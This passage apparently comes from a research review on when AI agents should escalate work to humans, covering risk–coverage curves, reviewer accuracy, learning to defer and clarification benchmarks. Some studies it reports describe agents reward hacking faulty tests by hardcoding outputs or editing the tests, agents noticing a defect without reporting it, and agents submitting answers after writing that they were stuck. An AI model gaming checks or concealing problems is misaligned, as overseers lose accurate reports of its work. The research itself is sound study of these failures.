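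In Che and colleagues' tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The confidence scores came from a small probe of the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether a model that states its confidence in words would learn as well.

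The approach also gives every training case both a score and an outcome, so a developer can draw the whole curve without separate forced attempts, and an owner whose costs change can move the threshold without retraining. For agents, it requires a training environment where they can safely finish every task.

### Agents trained to ask people

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that decline to answer questions, mostly short factual ones. An agent that asks a person gets information back and continues with the task, so it would get no practice at asking if it were forced to work alone throughout training. In 2026, a few groups trained models to ask, with another language model simulating the user.

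In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) measured needless questions directly. They used queries about financial tables, some of them ambiguous, such as a request for an amount with no year given. When a query was ambiguous, the model earned 0.3 for asking and lost 0.3 for not asking. When it was clear, the model lost 0.3 for asking and earned nothing for not asking. If a query has probability b of being ambiguous, asking instead of not asking changes the expected reward by 0.6 · b − 0.3 · (1 − b). Based on this reward alone, the model should ask whenever b exceeds one third, a threshold at which two in three questions are needless.

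The 7-billion-parameter model trained with a bonus for asking asked about 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones. Without the bonus, it asked about 17.1% and 3.6%. Only about 16% of the training queries were ambiguous. If the test queries had the same mix, the bonus made the model ask roughly six times as often, mostly by moving its threshold, and the share of needless questions rose from about 52% to 61%. A question counts as needless here if annotators had labelled the query clear, though the model might still have got some of those queries wrong without asking. The bonus also raised the score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.736 to 0.795, but asking has little downside in a simulation.

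A developer can also set how often an agent should ask and let training adjust the penalty per question. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) gave a coding model an average budget of questions per task. During training, the penalty rose when the model exceeded the budget and fell when it asked less. Before training, the model asked 0.86 questions per task, and its code passed 69% of the tests. With a budget of 0.75, two runs asked 0.72 and 0.78 questions per task, and their code passed about 75% and 76% of the tests. Budgets of 0.25 or less made results worse than before training, and budgets above 1 brought no further gain.

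On tasks where the model asked exactly one question both before and after training, its test pass rate rose by 7.1 percentage points, so part of the overall gain came from better questions or better code rather than better decisions about when to ask. Every task had a deliberately damaged description, so the experiment could not show whether the model would also have asked questions when the description was clear.

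Other results on the timing of questions are mixed. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), rewarding well-aimed questions improved both precision and recall. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), which used simulated customers, found that agents in training learned what to ask more readily than when to stop.

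## What the curve leaves out: the human's errors, costs and authority

A risk–coverage curve doesn't measure what happens to a case after the agent escalates it. The person who takes over may get it wrong, take a long time, or do worse because the agent has already tried. Some cases also need a person even though the agent would have completed them, because a rule reserves the decision for someone else.

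### The agent and the reviewer together

With a for the agent's success rate on the cases it keeps and h for the reviewer's on the cases it escalates, READY's formula for the reliability of the whole system is

R = c · a + (1 − c) · h.

READY assumed an h of 0.90. In the 100-task example, the agent completes 70 tasks if it escalates none. The table shows the totals when it escalates 20.

| Policy | Completed by the agent | Total if the reviewer solves 60% | Total if the reviewer solves 50% |
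|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 68 | 66 |
| Offloading | 60 | 72 | 70 |
| Risk-tracking | 68 | 80 | 78 |

With a reviewer who solves half of the escalated tasks, offloading uses 20 reviews and leaves the total at 70, where it started. The agent's success rate without escalation is 1 − e = c · a + (1 − c) · (1 − q), where q is the escalated failure rate. Subtracting this from R gives

R − (1 − e) = (1 − c) · [h − (1 − q)].

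Escalation therefore raises reliability only if the reviewer succeeds more often on the escalated cases than the agent would have. The agent would have completed 10% of the tasks it escalates under risk-tracking, 50% under offloading and 70% under random escalation. Even a weak reviewer can therefore improve reliability under risk-tracking, but under random escalation the reviewer must be right more than 70% of the time.

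### Cases that are hard for both

The table uses the same h for every policy, but people tend to struggle with many of the tasks the agent fails. Suppose the reviewer solves 80% of the tasks the agent would complete and 40% of those it would fail. Offloading sends ten of each, so h is 60% and the total is 72, as before. The risk-tracking agent sends 18 tasks it would fail and 2 it would complete. The reviewer solves 8.8 of those on average, so h falls to 44% and the total to about 77. Its lead over offloading therefore shrinks from eight tasks to about five.

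The better an agent picks out its own failures, the lower h falls. An owner who tested this reviewer on a random sample of all 100 tasks would find a success rate of 68% and expect the risk-tracking system to complete nearly 82 of the 100.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, measured this overlap between two coding models, a junior one with 1.5 billion parameters and a senior one with 7 billion. Both attempted the same 257 short programming tasks. The published rates imply these counts:

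| | Senior solves | Senior fails |
|---|---|---|
| Junior solves | 154 | 6 |
| Junior fails | 54 | 43 |

The senior model solves 81% of all the tasks but only 56% of the 97 that the junior model fails. If the junior model escalated exactly those 97, the pair would solve 214 tasks, or 83.3%. Applying the senior model's 81% to every escalation would give a prediction of 93%. All 97 escalations are warranted by the failure-only standard, although the senior model also fails 43 of those tasks.

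The two models come from the same family, so they may share more weaknesses than an agent and a person do. But people and models share weaknesses too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 people wildlife-camera photographs that an AI had passed to humans and asked whether each contained an animal. When people did not see the AI's guess, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it would have labelled correctly and 50.5% of those it would have got wrong, which is about what they would have scored by flipping a coin.

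### The general rule for escalating

The cost rule from earlier assumed a reviewer who is always right. To drop that assumption, let p be the agent's chance of success on a case and h the reviewer's chance on the same case. A review costs L and an error costs W. Keeping the case costs (1 − p) · W on average, and escalating it costs L + (1 − h) · W. Escalating is cheaper when

h − p > L / W.

Escalation is warranted only if the reviewer's chance of success exceeds the agent's by more than the review cost divided by the error cost. Setting h to 1 gives the earlier rule.

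Suppose again that one error is as bad as four reviews, so escalating a task pays off only if the reviewer's chance of solving it is more than 25 percentage points higher than the agent's. If the reviewer solves 60% of the tasks it receives, the agent should escalate only those it has less than a 35% chance of solving itself. The risk-tracking agent should then stop after 20 escalations rather than 30. Those 20 reviews lower the total cost from 120 units to 100. Offloading 20 hard tasks instead raises the cost from 120 to 132, because the reviewer is only ten points better than the agent on them. The owner loses money even though selective risk falls and the system completes two more tasks.

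Shaikh derives the same threshold for an agent that can hand over a task partway through, with an extra term for the work the agent has left to do. That term makes early escalation more attractive. The formula ignores the benefit of waiting for more evidence. In a simulation, a policy using the formula escalated 68% of cases and got 93.4% right, while a policy that accounted for this benefit escalated 40% and got 96.0% right.

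When L, W and h are the same for every case, the rule ranks cases by p alone, as a risk–coverage curve assumes. When h varies, that ranking can be wrong. Suppose the agent and the reviewer each have a 30% chance of solving one case, while on another the agent has a 60% chance and the reviewer 95%. A ranking by failure risk escalates the first case, where review doesn't improve the chance of success, and leaves the second with the agent, where review would raise it by 35 percentage points.

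Researchers call the problem of choosing between a model and a particular expert "learning to defer". In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that when reviews are free and all errors count equally, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Their method learns from examples of the expert's past decisions and trains the model and the deferral rule together, so the model can specialize in cases the expert gets wrong. Such a model might look worse on a risk–coverage curve at full coverage, because its training puts less emphasis on the cases it will hand over, even if the model and expert perform better together.

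They tested the method on small photographs, using labels sampled from crowdworkers' answers as the expert's answers. The workers were correct about 95.2% of the time overall. A comparison method trained the model separately, then deferred when the expert seemed more likely than the model to be right.

| Method | Coverage | Model's accuracy on kept images | System accuracy | Workers' accuracy on deferred images (inferred) |
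|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% | about 93% |
| Trained separately | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% | about 91% |

The last column, calculated from the reliability formula, shows that the workers did worse on deferred images than on images in general. The separately trained system was no more accurate than the workers would have been on their own, but it used them for only a fifth of the images. Training together raised accuracy by 1.2 points and the share of images labelled by humans by 28 points, so it is the better choice only if avoiding one error is worth more than about 23 extra labels.

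### How a handover changes the reviewer's work

Many evaluations estimate h from people who worked without AI. This assumes that a person who receives an escalated case acts as if the agent had never been involved.

Bondi and colleagues tested this by varying what people saw beside each photograph. With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. A note saying that the AI had deferred raised accuracy to 61.9%, perhaps because people took more care with images they expected to be difficult. Showing the AI's guess did harm. When the guess was wrong and appeared without the note, people were right only 41.9% of the time, worse than chance.

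Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less welcome effect of the same kind of note. They gave 259 doctors and other clinicians written cases of acute breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once. Without AI, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. That rate rose to 42% when the AI withheld its doubtful predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. Overall accuracy in that condition was 55%, compared with 62% without AI and 50% when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. The difference between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments probably was not.

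The AI in this study still showed its predictions for the other possible causes, so clinicians may have taken its silence about one cause as a sign that the cause was absent. Bondi and colleagues' task had only one question, so silence could not mislead anyone in that way. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference. An owner should measure h by giving reviewers the same message and the same view of the agent's work that they will have in deployment.

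The reason for the handover and its timing also matter. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers at Alibaba across 680,676 chats in August 2024. Some workers supervised an AI agent on standardised requests and took over when it had difficulty, while the others handled every chat themselves. The researchers compared each of the 11,069 chats that the agent started with a similar chat that a person had handled from beginning to end.

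| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.86 |

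For technical problems, workers restored service quality, but the chats took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. Takeovers prompted by customers' frustration went badly. They came later in the chat, and workers replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Some of these poor results may have another cause, because the matching could not identify customers who would have become angry with anyone.

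Workers who stepped in on their own did so earlier and lost less. But waiting can give the agent a better estimate. In Shaikh's coding test, the AUROC of the running estimate rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. An owner who chooses when to escalate has to weigh that improvement against handing the reviewer a case in worse condition.

The last row also shows how much selective risk depends on the definition of failure. Customers came back about as often after the agent's solo chats as after human ones, but they rated the agent's chats almost a point lower. Supervising the agent also raised ratings by 0.09 points on chats that the same workers handled without AI, apparently because they had more attention to spare. A curve drawn from the agent's own cases can't include that benefit.

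### Questions about missing information

An agent can be able to do a task and still lack a fact that only a person knows. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) removed details from software and database tasks, or added contradictions, so that an agent would discover the problem only while working. With complete information, leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks. When the models had a tool for asking questions and had to decide when to use it, the best results were 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks.

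Such a question looks needless if the agent, when forced to attempt the task, happens to guess right. If it guesses wrong, the question counts as warranted, but on the curve the failure looks like a limit of the agent's ability. An owner might then buy a stronger model when a better instruction would have solved the problem.

The general rule still applies if h stands for the agent's own chance of success once it has the answer. Suppose an instruction doesn't say which of two date formats to use, and the agent has a 95% chance of success if it knows the format and 50% if it has to guess. Asking is worthwhile whenever the cost of answering is less than 45% of the cost of an error, and answering this question takes seconds. The evaluator measures the two chances by running the task with the missing fact supplied, and again without it and with no way to ask.

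*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* also scores the questions directly. Each task has a list of all its gaps, which the benchmark calls blockers. A language model acting as the human compares each question with the list, and either supplies the missing fact or replies that the question is irrelevant. Precision is the share of questions that address a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. If a task has three blockers and the agent asks four questions, two of which resolve a blocker each, its precision is 50% and its recall is 67%. The combined score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, or 57% here. Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, so an owner who finds questions little trouble but wrong guesses very harmful should look at recall separately.

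The researchers found that agents failed in different ways. GPT models mostly did not notice the gaps. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude models wrote that they were stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Gemini models asked more often, but too vaguely to get the fact they needed. A single operating point would not distinguish an agent that misses gaps from one that notices them and carries on.

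Instructions can move that operating point a long way. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on the same kind of task, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Strongly worded instructions to ask questions and an extra tool for asking them raised OpenAI Codex's success rate from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The best set-up found for Claude Code raised its success rate only from 3% to 15%. All the agents still left many blockers unresolved, so asking too few questions was a bigger problem than asking irrelevant ones.

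### Escalations that a rule requires

Some cases should go to a person however likely the agent is to succeed. A support agent may be able to work out a refund correctly but have no authority to pay it. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends treating ability and authority separately, so that a system may draft the explanation of a refund but needs a separate check before issuing one.

An agent that obeys such a rule can look worse on a risk–coverage curve than one that ignores it. Suppose ten of the routine tasks in the 100-task example require approval, and the agent would complete all ten correctly. The risk-tracking agent escalates them along with its usual 20. It keeps 70 tasks and fails 12 of them, so its selective risk rises from 15% to 17%. Its escalated failure rate falls from 90% to 60%, because it would have correctly completed 12 of the 30 tasks it escalated.

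The evaluator can fix this by removing the ten tasks before drawing the curve. On the other 90, both agents keep 70 tasks and fail 12 of them, and both have an escalated failure rate of 90%. The evaluator then reports compliance separately. The first agent escalated all ten required cases, and the second escalated none.

An agent can do ordinary work well and still fail to escalate when a policy requires it. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 400 synthetic episodes of medical office work, such as answering a patient's message or processing a refill request. The models chose whether to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. A written policy, rather than the agent's chance of failing, determined when a clinician had to take over. In one episode, a routine request for thyroid medication became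 urgent when the patient mentioned palpitations, tremor and weight loss. On episodes with complete and consistent information, the best model made an acceptable choice 97% of the time. Yet the five models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations, even with a prompt that warned them about missed escalations.

Stated confidence did little to identify wrong decisions, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.77, and escalating on low confidence brought no improvement for any model. In several cases, a model's stated reasons included the danger, but it then chose a milder action. Llama-3.2-3B requested clarification in 70% of episodes that required escalation and escalated in only 10%. An evaluator who counted every request for help as an escalation would have missed most of these failures to escalate.

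Zheng and colleagues counted missed escalations as failures in their risk–coverage curve, which makes it suited to judging escalations. They added keyword rules for danger signs, contradictions and missing facts, which cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%. But when they reworded the trigger phrases, for example replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea", the rules matched none of the new wordings. A rule based on a structured field, such as the amount of a refund, would avoid this weakness. One author wrote all the policy labels, no clinician checked them, and the largest model had under ten billion parameters, so the miss rates do not show how leading agents would behave in a clinic.

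### Defective tasks

A person may also need to know that the task itself is broken. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) used nine programming problems with faulty automatic tests, such as tests that rejected valid solutions. An agent that meets such a test can report the fault. It can also cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, by writing the expected outputs into its program or editing the test.

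Eight models attempted each problem five times under every combination of two measures: a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority and a written policy that prohibited the cheating.

| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither measure | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The share of problems that the models really solved stayed at about half, so they did not use the tool to avoid work. Of 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault. The result is strong but covers only nine problems, and Gomez had excluded six other models that rarely cheated to begin with. The instructions also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the advice.

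Forced attempts on such tasks are misleading whether they pass or fail. An agent can pass by editing the test, which makes its earlier report look needless, or it can write a correct program that fails the faulty test, which makes the report look like an admission that it could not do the work. Gomez therefore built separate checkers for all nine problems and used them to correct the test results. If the reviewer only solves the programming problem by hand, the faulty test remains in place for the next agent, so h should measure whether the reviewer repairs the test.

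Every task had a fault, but even with both measures, agents filed a report in only 26.4% of runs. Across all conditions, a model that read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments found some concern about the tests in 44% of runs. Many agents had evidently noticed a problem without reporting it, which outcomes alone would not show.

### Labelling the reasons

More than a third of Claude Code's stops were about vague requests, missing access or approval. An evaluator should label each case by the reason a person might be needed, to separate these stops from those caused by doubts about ability.

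| Reason | What a forced attempt can get wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may lack the ability | It says nothing about whether the reviewer would do better | The agent's and the reviewer's success on the same cases |
| A fact is missing | A lucky guess makes the question look needless | Success with and without the fact, and the share of gaps the agent asks about |
| A rule or lack of authority | Correct work makes a required escalation look needless | The share of required escalations the agent makes |
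| The task is defective | Cheating passes and correct work fails | Results under an independent check, and the accuracy of the report |

On a test set, the evaluator should assign the labels before any agent runs, as HiL-Bench did with its list of blockers. The agent's explanation is a useful second record but cannot replace the label, because an agent may give a poor reason for a warranted escalation or a good reason for a needless one. A case can have more than one label. A migration that is difficult and also needs approval belongs with the required escalations, since the agent had no choice about escalating it.

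Live work arrives without labels, so someone has to read a sample of cases and label them. The sample has to include cases the agent handled without escalating, because a missed approval or an unasked question does not appear in the escalation log. A sample of escalations alone would make every agent appear to follow the rules.

Labelling also helps in estimating the reviewer terms in the formula, L and h. Each reason should have its own estimates, because a missing password takes a minute to supply, while a failed repair may take an afternoon. To estimate h, the owner needs an independent check of the reviewer's results, such as a second reviewer or the eventual outcome. If the owner may later move the threshold, reviewers should also work through a random sample of the cases the agent now keeps.

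### Failures of unequal severity

Selective risk counts a misspelt label and a deleted database as one failure each. If the owner can put a value on errors, the general rule can account for the difference by giving each case its own W. Suppose a perfect reviewer is available and losses are measured in reviews. A task with a 50% chance of a four-review error has an expected loss of two reviews, while a task with a 2% chance of a 500-review error has an expected loss of ten. The second task should therefore be reviewed first, although a ranking by failure risk would put it last.

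For harms with no agreed price, Abbas and colleagues propose a separate upper limit on the probability of each one. The system must meet these limits before the owner compares costs, so savings elsewhere cannot compensate for a higher chance of a severe clinical error. Their framework also counts the cost of reviews and retries, so a cheap agent that escalates constantly does not appear efficient.

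An evaluator needs about 3,000 cases without a given harm to show with 95% confidence that an agent causes it in fewer than one case in 1,000. For rare and severe harms, a rule that always sends the action to a person will therefore often be easier to justify than a threshold chosen from a curve.

An average can also hide who suffers the errors. Mozannar and Sontag simulated tweet moderation and measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged harmless tweets if they were in African-American English. The gap was 23 percentage points for the model alone and 3 for the simulated reviewer. When the system chose between the two by confidence, the gap grew to 45 points, which the owner could not have foreseen from the error rates of either one alone.
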